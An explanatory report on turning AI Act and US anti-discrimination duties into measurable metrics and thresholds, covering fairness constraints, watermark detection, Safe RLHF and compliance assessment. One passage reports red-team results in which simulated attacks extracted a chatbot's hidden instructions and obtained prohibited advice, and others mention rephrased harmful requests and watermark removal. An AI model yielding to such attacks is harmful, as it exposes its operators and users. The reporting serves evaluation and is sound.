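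Before the amendment, only providers of high-risk systems could rely on this permission. It now also covers organisations that use high-risk systems, and those that provide or use other AI systems and models. In the recitals to the amending regulation, the European Union gives the example of tools that score applications for public permits, which can keep some groups from public services. The permission does not require those it newly covers to look for bias. In January 2026, the EU's data protection bodies asked for the processing to remain strictly necessary and clearly limited, as The National Law Review reported, and the final text keeps the words "strictly necessary". The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI*, so providers can use the permission well before the high-risk duties begin.

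Some training methods fit these conditions better than others. A multiplier method requires ethnicity data only during training, so the supplier can delete the data afterwards. Setting a different cut-off for each group requires the ethnicity of every future applicant, which is hard to reconcile with a duty to delete. Even with the multiplier method, a supplier that has deleted its data would have to collect new data to check a year later whether the gap has returned. The rule against sharing also makes it harder for an outside auditor to repeat the test.

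Permission to process the data does not make every correction lawful. In *Kalanke* (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a German rule that gave women automatic priority over equally qualified men in jobs where women were under-represented. A lower cut-off for women would go further than that rule, since it could favour a woman over a man with a higher score.

In the United States, the main obstacle is how the developer uses the information. Employment law forbids disparate impact, but it also forbids disparate treatment, which means treating someone differently because of race, sex or another protected characteristic. An employer that changes its decisions to avoid disparate impact can therefore commit disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven had discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because white candidates had done much better than black candidates.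 The Supreme Court ruled that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

A 1991 federal statute also forbids employers from adjusting scores or using different cut-offs in employment tests based on race or sex. If the hiring screen counts as such a test, lowering the cut-off for women until 32 pass would be illegal, even though it is the simplest way to reach a ratio of 0.8.

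A constraint during training is harder to classify. The finished model can apply one formula to everyone without using race or sex as an input. *Ricci* offers some support for this approach, since the Court said employers may consider how to make a test fair to everyone before they give it. The opposing argument is that the developer chose the formula because of its effect on racial groups. The model may also reach the target through features that correlate with group membership. For example, it might give credit for a career break, which would also help men who had taken one but not women who hadn't.

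Training several models without a constraint and choosing the one with the smallest gap is less direct, but race or sex still influences the choice. The Justice Department considers the four-fifths guidelines to rest on an unconstitutional reading of the law, so a developer might no longer be able to cite them to justify the correction.

### How much of transparency is measurable

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret their output. Engineers have measurable substitutes for parts of this duty, such as model complexity. A developer can limit complexity directly, for instance by allowing at most five features with non-zero weights. But the model can still be hard to interpret if one of those features is a score from another company's model.

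Another substitute is the fidelity of an explanation. If f is the model and h a simpler set of rules that is supposed to explain it, then

fidelity = P(h(X) = f(X))

An explanation with a fidelity of 0.92 matches the model's decision for 92 percent of applicants and misdescribes it for the rest. An explanation can have high fidelity and still be uninformative. If a screen rejects 95 percent of applicants, the rule "reject everyone" has a fidelity of 0.95, but a rejected applicant can't learn from it why they were rejected.

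For AI-generated content, the measurable quantity is how often software can detect a hidden mark. Article 50 of the Act requires providers to give such content marks that are effective, reliable, robust and interoperable, as far as technically feasible. *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) explains how providers can comply. The European Commission announced the final version on 10 June (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026), before the duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The July amendments delayed the deadline for watermarking, according to IAPP. The Code is voluntary, and about 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the European Commission.

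The Code gives several numbers, but none for how well detection must work. Images, audio and video normally need at least two layers of marking: signed metadata, which record in the file that AI produced the content, and an invisible watermark in the content itself. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark, and text shorter than 200 tokens doesn't need one. Providers with fewer than a million monthly users may charge for very heavy use of their detection tools if these are costly to run.

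A text must reach a minimum length before a watermark can be detected reliably, because the evidence builds up token by token. In one common design, the software secretly divides the vocabulary in half at each step and nudges the model towards one of the halves. Ordinary text takes about 50 percent of its tokens from the favoured half, while watermarked text might take 65 percent. In a text of 200 tokens, that means 130 instead of 100, which would happen by chance less than once in 50,000 texts. In a text of 50 tokens, it means about 33 instead of 25, which would happen by chance about once in 60.

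The Code by Bontcheva and colleagues requires providers to show reliability by measuring the detector's accuracy and demonstrating "low error rates" on varied samples, but it does not say how low. To assess robustness, providers use the same metrics after ordinary changes such as compression, cropping or paraphrasing, and also test deliberate attempts to remove or forge the mark. The Code sets no limit on how far performance may fall. Each provider uses its own benchmarks until recognised ones exist, and following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

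Even with a stated error rate, users would not know how far to trust a result, because that also depends on the share of texts that are marked, which is the base rate in Chouldechova's identity. Suppose a detector finds 95 percent of marked texts and wrongly flags 1 percent of the others. If one text in ten is marked, 91 percent of the flagged texts are marked. If only one in a hundred is, the figure drops to 49 percent. A teacher who relied on the detector in a class where AI use is that rare would be wrong in about half of their accusations. The Code lets providers restrict text detectors to verified experts, such as researchers and fact-checkers, because the results may mislead.

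Effectiveness depends on whether the people who see the content can access and understand the detection result. Bontcheva and colleagues write that "there is no quantitative evaluation metric linked to this Measure" and call for an assessment with users instead. Providers may run panel studies but don't have to.

Such studies can produce numbers, such as the share of participants who correctly explain what a label means. But that share depends on who takes part and where they see the label, so a developer can't calculate it from the model's outputs during training. The EU tested its icons for AI content on people in several member states. Participants noticed all the designs but found those with an explicit word such as "modified" significantly clearer. The Code now offers icons that say "AI generated" and "AI modified".

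## Experiments on whether trained-in constraints hold on new data

When a duty can be expressed as a metric, a developer can train a model to keep that metric within a limit, then measure it on cases outside the training data. In recent experiments, constrained models often stayed near their limits on new cases from the same population, but violations grew when data were scarce or one group was small. There is much less evidence on populations that differ from the one used in training.

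### A limit on the model itself

Some limits, such as a cap on how many connections a network uses, carry over to new data automatically. Ramirez and colleagues trained a neural network to recognise handwritten digits and wanted it to use only about half of its connections, as a developer might if memory were short. They first added a fixed penalty on the number of connections. A very small penalty weight left 84.5 percent of the connections in use, and a fairly large one left 25.3 percent. It took five more runs to reach 50.5 percent. At about eight minutes per run, the seven runs took nearly an hour, while a constrained method can reach the target in one.

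The search did more to bring the network close to the limit than to improve its accuracy. After the second run, the network had 25.3 percent of its connections and still classified 99.97 percent of the training images correctly, so a developer who stopped there would have met the limit with no visible loss of accuracy. The final network had 50.5 percent of its connections, slightly over the limit.

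A model can meet a limit on selection rates or error rates in training and break it after release, because those rates depend on the data. The model's number of connections stays the same whatever the data.

### Predicting income from census records

Early work on fairness constraints focused on meeting the limit in the training sample. Agarwal and colleagues (2018) replaced the constrained problem with a series of ordinary ones in which some mistakes were weighted more heavily than others. According to *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (Taturyan, Laclau and Clémençon, 2026), the method combines the results into a randomised model with the lowest training error that the constraint allows. The two-data-set method from Cotter's group and the safety test that Thomas and colleagues used on Brazilian students' grades both address the risk that such a model may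 break the constraint on new cases.

Neural networks are a harder test because no known algorithm is guaranteed to solve their constrained training problem. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) compared several methods on US census data in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*. Their research is the basis for the humancompatible-train library.

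The first experiment used a small network to predict whether people in Oklahoma earn more than $50,000. Of the 17,917 records, 80 percent were used for training, 10 percent for choosing settings and 10 percent for the final test. Race was removed from the inputs, and each method was trained ten times. The constraint allowed the average loss for white and non-white people to differ by at most 0.005. It was applied to the loss because the loss, unlike a selection rate, changes smoothly with the parameters.

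Two versions of the augmented Lagrangian method met this limit on the training data. On the records set aside for choosing settings, the smoothed version exceeded it by an average of 0.0074 over five runs, which is more than the limit itself. Without any constraint, the excess was 0.020.

Kliachkin and colleagues also measured how far each group's selection rate was from the average of the two groups' rates. Zero means the two rates are equal. The figures after ± are standard deviations across the ten runs.

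| Training method | Inequality in selection rates, training | Inequality in selection rates, test | Wrong predictions, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.095 ± 0.003 | 0.098 ± 0.005 | 20.9% ± 1.9 |
| Fairness penalty | 0.091 ± 0.011 | 0.091 ± 0.016 | 21.1% ± 1.9 |
| Augmented Lagrangian, smoothed | 0.074 ± 0.005 | 0.083 ± 0.006 | 22.3% ± 1.3 |
| Augmented Lagrangian, plain | 0.083 ± 0.009 | 0.058 ± 0.012 | 24.4% ± 0.7 |
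| Stochastic Ghost | 0.082 ± 0.020 | 0.086 ± 0.024 | 23.9% ± 2.0 |

With the smoothed method, roughly 70 percent of the improvement in training carried over to the test, and the method lowered accuracy by 1.4 percentage points. The plain method did better on selection rates but lowered accuracy by 3.5 points. It also did much worse on a similar index of unequal precision, which rose from 0.057 in training to 0.221 in the test. The paper doesn't explain this rise.

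Those losses in accuracy are larger than they look. In the data, 31 percent of white and 21 percent of non-white people earn more than $50,000. A program that always answered "no" would be wrong between 21 and 31 percent of the time, and its selection rates would be equal, at zero.

Some of the settings that Kliachkin and colleagues tried produced models close to that useless program. When they raised the weight of the fairness penalty to 4, the model exceeded the limit by only 0.001, but training had reduced its loss only from about 0.7 to 0.676. A report that a model met its constraint is therefore of little use unless it also gives the model's accuracy.

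The variation between runs also matters to anyone who must approve a single model. With the Stochastic Ghost method, which estimates each step from random batches of varying size, the standard deviation of the inequality across runs was more than a quarter of its average. Two models trained with the same code and data could differ noticeably in how they treat the two groups.

### Small samples and small groups

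In *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning*, Laakom, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied the gap in fairness between training and test data. They trained networks on 250 to 2,500 cases from the COMPAS records of defendants, with 1,050 runs per data point. Their methods added fairness penalties to the loss rather than imposing hard limits. Every method looked fairer on the training data than on new cases, especially when there was little training data. Some penalties doubled this gap compared with ordinary training.

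One penalty targeted the difference between men's and women's average scores. On new data, the difference was 0.056 after training on 250 cases and 0.026 after training on 2,500. Laakom and colleagues then drew half of every training batch from each sex to give the smaller group equal weight at each step. This reduced the difference to 0.042 with 250 cases and 0.003 with 2,500. With a second penalty, the same change reduced the difference from 0.098 to 0.008 at 2,500 cases.

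A third hardly changed, from 0.136 to 0.126. Its result also barely varied with the amount of data, so the penalty was probably too weak to begin with. Balancing the batches takes little compute, but it helped least where data were scarcest. The metric compares average scores, which can be equal even when selections are very unequal, as the earlier example of 100 women with identical scores showed.

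The mathematics explains why small groups cause trouble. In the version of the metric that Laakom and colleagues use, replacing one person in the sample can change the measured gap by at most

1/(n₀ + 2) + 1/(n₁ + 2)

where n₀ and n₁ are the sizes of the two groups. With 500 women and 500 men, one person can shift the gap by 0.4 percentage points. With 50 women and 950 men, the figure is 2 points, although the total is the same. A model can therefore fit the accidents of a small group much more easily. For equal error rates, the limiting number is the smallest combination of group and outcome, such as women who would do the job well, and that may be a handful of people.

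A developer can allow for this by reporting a pessimistic estimate. *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) describes a test with 10,000 classifiers, each trained on 1,000 records from a home-equity credit data set. For each classifier, the researchers calculated unfairness in the sample, unfairness in the full data set, and the worst unfairness among all populations close to the sample. The worst-case value was usually above the full-data value, as a cautious estimate should be. However, the added margin can cause a model with acceptable unfairness to fail.

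### Several limits at once

In a second experiment, Kliachkin and colleagues predicted income in Virginia and imposed five limits at once, one for each marital status. Each group's average loss had to stay within 0.05 of the average for the five groups. Over ten runs, the unconstrained model broke the limit for widowed, divorced and never-married people. A model with a tuned penalty met all five limits in training but eventually broke the one for divorced people on the test data. The three constrained methods stayed within the limits.

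This is weaker evidence against penalties than it seems. Kliachkin and colleagues had tuned the penalty on the validation data, where a weight of 0.4 gave a loss of 0.512 and exceeded the limit by 0.001. A weight of 0.5 met the limit but raised the loss to 0.550. The smoothed augmented Lagrangian had a loss of 0.53 to 0.54, so the penalised model with a weight of 0.4 had a lower loss but no safety margin. Kliachkin and colleagues describe the overall performance as comparable. The constrained method's clearer advantage was that its results depended less on the settings. All of these losses were well above the unconstrained model's 0.432.

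In *humancompatible.train*, a shorter paper on the software, Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025) limited selection rates instead of losses. They used 46,144 records from Virginia and required each of the five groups' rates to be within five percentage points of the overall rate. In five one-minute runs, both constrained methods they tried kept the rates within this limit.

Users of the census benchmark can define far more than five groups: combining characteristics gives up to 5.7 billion protected subgroups. The survey behind the benchmark goes to about 3.5 million households a year, so most of those subgroups must be empty, and no training method can balance error rates for subgroups that have no members in the data.

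Leaving out combinations of attributes, such as race and sex, is risky too. Suppose an employer has equal numbers of Black women, Black men, white women and white men among its applicants, and selects all the Black women and all the white men. The selection rate is 50 percent for women, men, Black applicants and white applicants, yet the employer has rejected every Black man and every white woman. Dentcheva and Tian review earlier research on this problem in *Fairness in multi-class multi-group classification problems via contextual coherent risk measures* (2026). They also cite findings that fairness methods can make individual decisions more arbitrary, so that retraining with a different random seed reverses the result for some people while the group figures stay the same.

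### When the population changes

The two census experiments split one state's records at random, so the training and test data came from the same population. An employer's applicants next year are not a random sample of this year's, so whether a constraint still holds for them depends on what has changed and which metric the developer limited.

The simplest change is in the mix of groups. If r₀ is the selection rate for men, r₁ the rate for women and π the share of women among applicants, the overall selection rate is

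r₀ + π(r₁ − r₀)

The hiring screen's overall selection rate is 35 percent when half the applicants are women and 32 percent when four-fifths are, but the gap between the groups stays at ten points. Taturyan and colleagues use this to redefine equal selection rates as a form of stability, in which a model selects both groups at the same rate exactly when its overall selection rate doesn't depend on π, the mix of applicants. A limit on the gap therefore still holds when the mix changes, as long as the women who apply are otherwise like earlier women applicants and the men like earlier men.

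*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) considers populations in which the base rate, or share of positive cases, changes within a group, but the positive and negative cases each still look like earlier ones. The paper proves that equalized odds carries over exactly under this assumption, while the values of some other fairness criteria can change even though the model stays the same.

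The hiring screen selects 60 percent of able women and 10 percent of other women. If the number of able women per 100 rises from 40 to 50, the screen will select 30 + 5 = 35 women, and the ratio of their selection rate to the men's will rise from 0.75 to 0.875. If the number falls to 30, it will select 18 + 7 = 25, and the ratio will drop to 0.625. The same software would pass the four-fifths rule in one year and fail it in another, even though its error rates stayed the same.

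This favours constraining error rates when base rates are likely to change. But the assumption is strong, because error rates can also change if a new kind of job attracts people with different backgrounds.

### Limits on a chatbot's harm score

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues published in 2024, applies constrained training to language models. In ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot trains to earn a high reward. Safe RLHF collects separate judgements of helpfulness and harmfulness and uses the second set to train a cost model. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) gives the resulting problem as

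maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ d

Here x is a prompt, y the chatbot's answer, r the reward, c the cost and d the limit. An adjustable multiplier enforces the limit.

The constraint limits only the average score that the cost model gives to another model's answers. If 90 answers score −2 and ten score +10, the average is −0.8, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the cost model rates ten answers as very harmful.

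The meaning of zero also needs attention. A cost model of this type learns from comparisons through the formula

P(answer 1 is the more harmful) = σ(c₁ − c₂)

where σ converts the difference between two scores into a probability. Adding 5 to every score leaves all the differences unchanged, so the comparisons fit equally well, but many models that met a limit of zero would now break it. Safe RLHF deals with this by adding terms that push the scores of harmful answers up and those of harmless answers down. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, which adds the Seldonian safety test to Safe RLHF, leaves those terms out. Its comparisons alone therefore don't determine where the line between safe and harmful falls.

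The resulting method, HC-RLHF, trains against a stricter limit than the one it has to meet. In 30 trials with a small model, a limit of zero and a permitted failure rate of 10 percent, it never returned a model that broke the limit on a large held-out data set. Zero failures in 30 independent trials would rule out a failure rate above about 9.5 percent with 95 percent confidence, just enough to support the guarantee. But the trials were not fully independent, because the researchers drew their training sets by resampling. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, so the experiment provides no example of the test rejecting a bad model.

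In a second experiment, the researchers tightened the limit in steps, using 72,000 prompts for training and 4,000 for the safety test. On held-out data, Safe RLHF met limits of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12, while HC-RLHF met all five. The researchers ran only one trial at each limit, so the comparison suggests that a safety margin in training helps but is not enough to estimate how often Safe RLHF would fail.

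They also asked GPT-4, which had no part in the training, to compare the two methods' answers to 100 new prompts. It judged HC-RLHF's answer less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29, with 25 ties. This difference is of borderline statistical significance. The cost model used in training rated at least 97 percent of HC-RLHF's answers as safe. The two results are compatible, since one of two safe answers can still be more harmful than the other, but GPT-4's judgments are much less decisive than the cost model's scores.

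The guarantee assumes that users' prompts resemble those in the safety data. The HC-RLHF paper acknowledges that harmful requests could become more common after release, or that people could rephrase them to avoid detection. Users who want a harmful answer have a reason to rephrase their requests, so this assumption is harder to defend for a chatbot than for a hiring screen.

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several later methods that change how developers impose the limit. RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs, which addresses the problem of a good average hiding a few very harmful answers. SafeDPO replaces reinforcement learning with supervised learning. The paper's own method, LARA, leaves the chatbot's parameters unchanged and applies the trade-off while the chatbot generates text.

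Many of these methods depend on a learned cost. In an August 2026 experiment, *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures harmfulness with the cost model that the Safe RLHF team published. Harm that this model fails to detect doesn't count against the limit.

### Meeting a limit on the wrong quantity

The Oklahoma experiment also showed that a model can meet a constraint without achieving its purpose. The switching subgradient method reduces the loss while the constraint holds and works to restore the constraint when it doesn't. Of all the methods that Kliachkin and colleagues tested, it kept the difference in loss between white and non-white people closest to its limit. But on the test data, the resulting model was more unequal than the unconstrained model on two metrics that a court or regulator might use. Its index of unequal selection rates was 0.103, compared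 with 0.098, and its index of unequal error rates was 0.168, compared with 0.155.

A developer can find that mismatch by calculating the other metrics. Errors in the recorded outcomes, such as supervisors' prejudiced ratings, are harder to find because a random split puts the same errors in both the training and test data.

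## Who chooses the metric and the threshold, and how

The researchers in the Oklahoma experiment chose which gap between white and non-white people to limit, and a court might have chosen a different one. Under the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system usually makes this choice first. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues identify four decisions behind any claim that a model is accurate enough: which metrics to use, how to balance them, which data to measure them on, and what result to accept. They argue that none of these is purely technical, because each affects which errors count and who suffers from them.

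### Four decisions about a melanoma detector

Suppose that 0.2 percent of the moles people photograph with a skin-cancer app are malignant. A program that always answers "benign" would be 99.8 percent accurate but would miss every malignant mole.

A real detector gives each mole a score, and the developer chooses the cut-off. With a selective cut-off, the detector might find 14 of the 20 melanomas and wrongly flag 100 harmless moles. With a more sensitive one, it might find 18 and wrongly flag 499.

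| Metric | Always "benign" | Selective setting | Sensitive setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanomas found (recall) | 0% | 70% | 90% |
| Flagged moles that are malignant (precision) | None flagged | 12% | 3.5% |
| Accuracy | 99.8% | 98.9% | 95.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 84.5% | 92.5% |
| F1 score | 0 | 0.21 | 0.07 |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of melanomas classified correctly and the share of harmless moles classified correctly. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either is low. Accuracy is highest for the useless program, F1 for the selective setting and balanced accuracy for the sensitive one, so a developer can justify any of the three by choosing the metric.

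The second decision, how to balance the metrics, comes down to how many false alarms a missed melanoma is worth. If the answer is U, the total cost of the errors is

U × (missed melanomas) + (false alarms)

When U is below about 7, always answering "benign" has the lowest cost. The selective setting is best between 7 and 100, and the sensitive setting is best above 100. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues point out that it is controversial even to assume a valid U exists, because some ethicists deny that a death can be weighed against the efficiency of a health service.

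Developers often make this judgement without stating U. A generalised F-score has a parameter β that is supposed to express how much more recall matters than precision:

F = (1 + β²) × precision × recall / (β² × precision + recall)

A developer who considers recall twice as important as precision might set β = 2, but the selective setting would still score much higher. The sensitive setting scores higher only when β exceeds 8. An auditor who reads "β = 2" in the documentation could hardly work out how many false alarms the developer was willing to accept to find one more cancer. Reporting recall and precision separately avoids this problem, but then each needs its own threshold.

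The third decision is what test data to use. Twenty melanomas are too few to measure recall well, since finding 18 of them is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 68 to 99 percent. A developer might instead collect a test set in which half the moles are malignant. This makes the recall estimate more certain, but it raises the sensitive setting's precision from 3.5 to 95 percent, which no user of the app would experience. Developers also have to decide whether to divide the data by photograph or by patient. Dividing by photograph can put pictures of one person in both the training and test data, which makes the result a less reliable measure of performance on new patients.

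### Five ways to set a threshold

The last decision is what result to accept. One option is to require the model to match human performance. Suppose dermatologists find between 60 and 95 percent of melanomas, with an average of 80. A model that finds 80 percent would catch as many cancers as they do overall, but the patients of the best dermatologists would be worse off. Requiring 95 percent would protect those patients, but it would also exclude a model that would help most of the others. Both thresholds assume that human performance is acceptable and that the comparison is fair. The comparison is unfair if the dermatologists had only photographs to judge, because in a clinic they could also examine the skin and ask about the patient's history. The standard is also unclear when the model finds more cancers than the dermatologists but raises more false alarms.

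A developer can instead compare the model with the whole procedure it replaces, as Thomas and colleagues did when they required a new insulin policy to cause no more low blood sugar than the old one. This is impossible for an entirely new use, which has no old procedure. It also assumes that someone has measured the old procedure and that it was tolerable, whereas a hiring model that matches a prejudiced interview panel keeps the prejudice. The comparison also depends on whether the model replaces people or works alongside them. If general practitioners notice half of all melanomas and an app finds 60 percent of those they miss, together they find 80 percent, so an app much weaker than a dermatologist could still be worth using. That calculation fails if doctors look less carefully because they have the app. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues add that a replacement might need to outperform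 the old procedure, since people may find its decisions harder to contest.

Environmental regulators often require the best available technology, and the AI Act's reference to the state of the art works similarly. This standard is adequate only if the best products are good enough. If the leading melanoma app finds only 60 percent of cancers, one that finds 58 percent is close to the state of the art but still misses 42 percent.

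A limit on absolute risk avoids that problem because it starts from the harm. A health authority might allow 100 missed melanomas per million moles checked. If 2,000 moles per million are melanomas, the app would have to find 95 percent of them. In a specialist clinic where 2 percent of moles are malignant, the same limit would require 99.5 percent. This method depends on people being able to count the harm and agree on how much to tolerate, which is easier for deaths than for unfair rejections. It can also block a useful product. An app that missed 200 melanomas per million would fail, even if its users would otherwise have had no check.

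Finally, the people affected can negotiate the metric and threshold. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues want developers to make these decisions through deliberation that leaves room for disagreement. A negotiated threshold has a claim to legitimacy if patients, doctors and the company all took part and understood the figures, but little if the people affected by the model's errors were absent. The parties may also fail to agree, as an American lender and its outside monitor did over how much predictive performance to give up for a fairer model.

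### A threshold based on the provider's own claim

Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Governance-as-Code*, combine a state-of-the-art minimum with the provider's own promise. Their software checks generative AI systems automatically before release. For robustness, it measures the share of simulated attacks that a system withstands and compares it with

threshold = max(floor, claimed level − tolerated drop)

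The claimed level comes from the provider's technical documentation. The provider declares the tolerated drop. The floor comes from a published benchmark, or from a harmonised standard once there is one. The software records all three with their sources, so an assessor can dispute them.

If a provider claims 0.92, tolerates a drop of 0.03 and must meet a floor of 0.85, the threshold is max(0.85, 0.92 − 0.03) = 0.89. A system passes if it withstands 90 percent of the attacks and fails at 88 percent.

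Under this formula, providers benefit from claiming less. A second provider with an equally good system could claim 0.88, which would lower its threshold to 0.85. Its system's robustness could then drop by 0.07 before it failed, compared with only 0.03 for the first provider's system. Claiming less than 0.88 brings no further benefit, because the threshold cannot go below the 0.85 floor. The first provider could also lower its threshold to 0.85 without changing its claim, by declaring a tolerated drop of 0.07.

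Competition may discourage low claims, since a buyer would probably prefer a chatbot with a claimed pass rate of 0.92 to one with a lower claim. That pressure is weaker if buyers rarely compare resistance to attacks, so the floor provides most of the protection. Until a standard sets the floor, the provider has some freedom to choose the benchmark used to set it. A benchmark score also may not be comparable with a pass rate on the provider's own attacks, because easier attacks produce a higher rate.

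Paul and Nandy tried the software on a chatbot that gave advice in a regulated field. Of 200 simulated attacks, 23 percent extracted the chatbot's hidden instructions and 8 percent obtained prohibited advice. They report both results as failures. Under the example's threshold of 0.89, the second would have passed, since the chatbot withstood 92 percent of those attempts. With 200 attacks, the margin of error around 0.89 is about four points, which is more than the three-point drop the provider tolerates, so chance alone could decide whether the system passes.

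To check for bias in free text, Paul and Nandy had to choose the metric as well. Their software repeats a request, changes only a detail such as the user's age or income, and compares eight features of the answers, including how strongly they recommend something and how often they hedge. A statistically significant difference in any feature counts as a failure. The chatbot failed on three of the eight after 500 queries. As with Colorado's draft test for insurers, a smaller sample would make this test easier to pass. Paul and Nandy acknowledge that the eight features will miss some kinds of bias.

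The software found all eight problems that a manual audit of the chatbot had found, and it took 18 hours of work instead of 72, so it can apply one reading of the Act quickly. But Paul and Nandy concede that their thresholds are based on expert judgement and that others could reasonably read the Act differently.

### Do independent readers reach the same requirement?

Even a rule that contains a number can be interpreted in different ways. The Uehiro Oxford Institute's *Strict-ish liability?*, a blog post, describes an experiment in which 52 programmers separately wrote software to enforce speed limits, using the same speed data from an hour-long commute. Their programs issued anywhere from no tickets at all to one for each sensor reading above the limit. The programmers had to decide whether consecutive readings were one offence or many, which the law had never needed to specify for police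 officers with speed guns.

Legal expertise did not solve the problem in a later experiment. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 teams to turn part of the US bankruptcy code into an advice tool. The text covers three kinds of debt that a person may still owe after bankruptcy, and a correct tool has to consider each separately. Only two tools did, one from the nine teams of computer scientists and one from the six teams that paired a computer scientist with a law student. In several mixed teams, the law student understood the rule but drew up a vague outline or flowchart, which the programmer followed literally.

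The teams also had to handle the phrase "undue hardship", which is about as open to interpretation as "appropriate accuracy". None of the computer science teams recognised it as ambiguous. Six left the user to interpret it, two borrowed a definition from disability law, and one omitted it. Five of the six mixed teams made the law harsher by replacing the phrase with strict versions of the courts' tests, partly because clear rules are easier to program. The participants were students working under time pressure, so professionals might do better.

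The best evidence on agreement about the AI Act comes from Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *AIReg-Bench*. They used a language model to write 120 excerpts of technical documentation for fictional high-risk systems. Six people with legal training rated the excerpts, three people to each, from 1 to 5 for how likely the system was to comply with a particular article. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.651, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Marino and colleagues call this moderate and too low for strong conclusions.

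Much of the disagreement came from one especially harsh rater and one especially lenient one, without whom alpha would have been 0.786. On average, the raters disagreed most about Articles 10 (data) and 15 (accuracy), the articles closest to a constraint on a model. The widest split was over risk management in a credit-scoring system, which received scores of 1, 5 and 5. A provider's chance of approval could therefore depend on who reads its file.

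*Tailoring EU AI Act Requirements from a System's Documentation* (Siqueira de Cerqueira, Kemell and colleagues, 2026) reports results that look more favourable. The paper's tool, TERE4AI, generated 250 requirements for two open-source systems, one that ranks CVs and one that analyses medical scans. Five AI ethics experts rated a sample of 37. A majority rated all 37 as correct and complete, and 35 as clear.

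The experts rated requirements that the tool had already written and did not write their own, so their ratings don't show whether separate translators would agree. Alpha was −0.13 for correctness and −0.12 for completeness. Almost every score was a 4 or a 5, and in that case alpha can be this low even when raters often agree. The ratings are therefore little help in judging which requirements were better. Some experts also noted that subjective wording left it unclear how much a developer had to do or how anyone would verify it.

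All five experts considered the CV tool high-risk. For the medical tool, three chose high-risk, one chose prohibited and one could not tell. Someone has to settle whether the law allows the medical tool at all before anyone can choose a threshold for it.

Many developers first learn what the Act requires from free online compliance checkers. *An Empirical Study and Assessment of EU AI Act Compliance Checkers* (Tao, Kahraman and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 of them. Ten covered the rules on which systems are prohibited and which are high-risk. Only four or five covered each of Articles 9 to 15, and four covered accuracy and robustness. A developer can therefore learn from a checker that a system is high-risk without learning what to measure.

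The checkers also interpreted the same rules differently. One treated any real-time biometric identification as prohibited, while another limited the ban to remote identification by law enforcement in public places. A chatbot-based checker classified one system as prohibited when it ran on GPT-4o and as high-risk when it ran on GPT-5. Tao and colleagues collected 48 reports from eight questionnaire-based checkers and found that, on average, 65 percent of the sentences contained hedging words such as "may". Some caution is justified when a checker lacks facts, but the reports often did not identify which missing fact would settle the question. The researchers did not calculate how often the checkers agreed overall.

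None of these studies asked separate teams to derive a metric and a threshold from the same article of the AI Act. The Act's accuracy rule requires more judgement than a speed limit does, so such teams would probably differ at least as much as the programmers did.

### The case for each decision-maker

Providers know how their systems fail, what data they have, and what a stricter threshold would cost. They are also legally responsible for the result. But a provider has a reason to choose a lenient threshold, because it pays for a stricter one and patients suffer the harm from missed cancers. CSET considers advance commitment critical in the EU's code for general-purpose models. Committing in advance prevents a provider from loosening the threshold just before a release, but the provider can still start with a lenient one.

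Regulators are better suited to deciding how much harm the public should accept because they answer to elected governments and can apply the same limit to competing products. But Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues note that outside assessors may lack the access and resources to examine a developer's choices. A regulator would also have to set a separate limit for each use, such as a minimum recall for melanoma apps.

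Standards bodies have experts in measurement, and their work could spare each provider from inventing its own test. They have a much weaker claim to decide how many false alarms are acceptable to avoid one missed cancer, because their members are unelected and the bodies usually avoid such questions. While the European accuracy standard remains unfinished, providers make nearly all of these decisions themselves.

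Different bodies could make these decisions. A health authority, after hearing from patients and doctors, could set a minimum recall and a maximum rate of false alarms. A standards committee could specify how to collect the photographs and divide them by patient. The provider could then choose any model and cut-off that met both limits, or commit to stricter limits.

This division has a weakness, because the decisions depend on one another. A provider could easily reach a minimum recall of 90 percent by choosing test photographs in which every melanoma is large and obvious, so the authority that sets the minimum would also need to approve the test.

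## Why two measurements of the same model can disagree

Even with an approved test, two assessors can reach different verdicts on the same model. They may draw different samples of applicants or divide people into different groups, or one may guess race from names while the other asks. With a chatbot, rewording the questions can be enough to change the verdict.

### The ratio and the significance test

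The hiring screen's ratio of 0.75 fails the four-fifths rule, but with only 100 applicants in each group, the gap could be due to chance. A significance test compares the gap with the variation that chance would produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

Here s₁ and s₂ are the groups' selection rates, n₁ and n₂ the numbers of applicants, and p the selection rate for both groups combined. By convention, a gap is significant if z is at least 1.96. A screen that treated both groups alike would produce a gap this large, in either direction, only about one time in 20.

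| Applicants per group | Selection rates | Ratio | z | Four-fifths rule | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% and 40% | 0.75 | 1.5 | Fails | Not significant |
| 1,000 | 30% and 40% | 0.75 | 4.7 | Fails | Significant |
| 10,000 | 45% and 50% | 0.90 | 7.1 | Passes | Significant |

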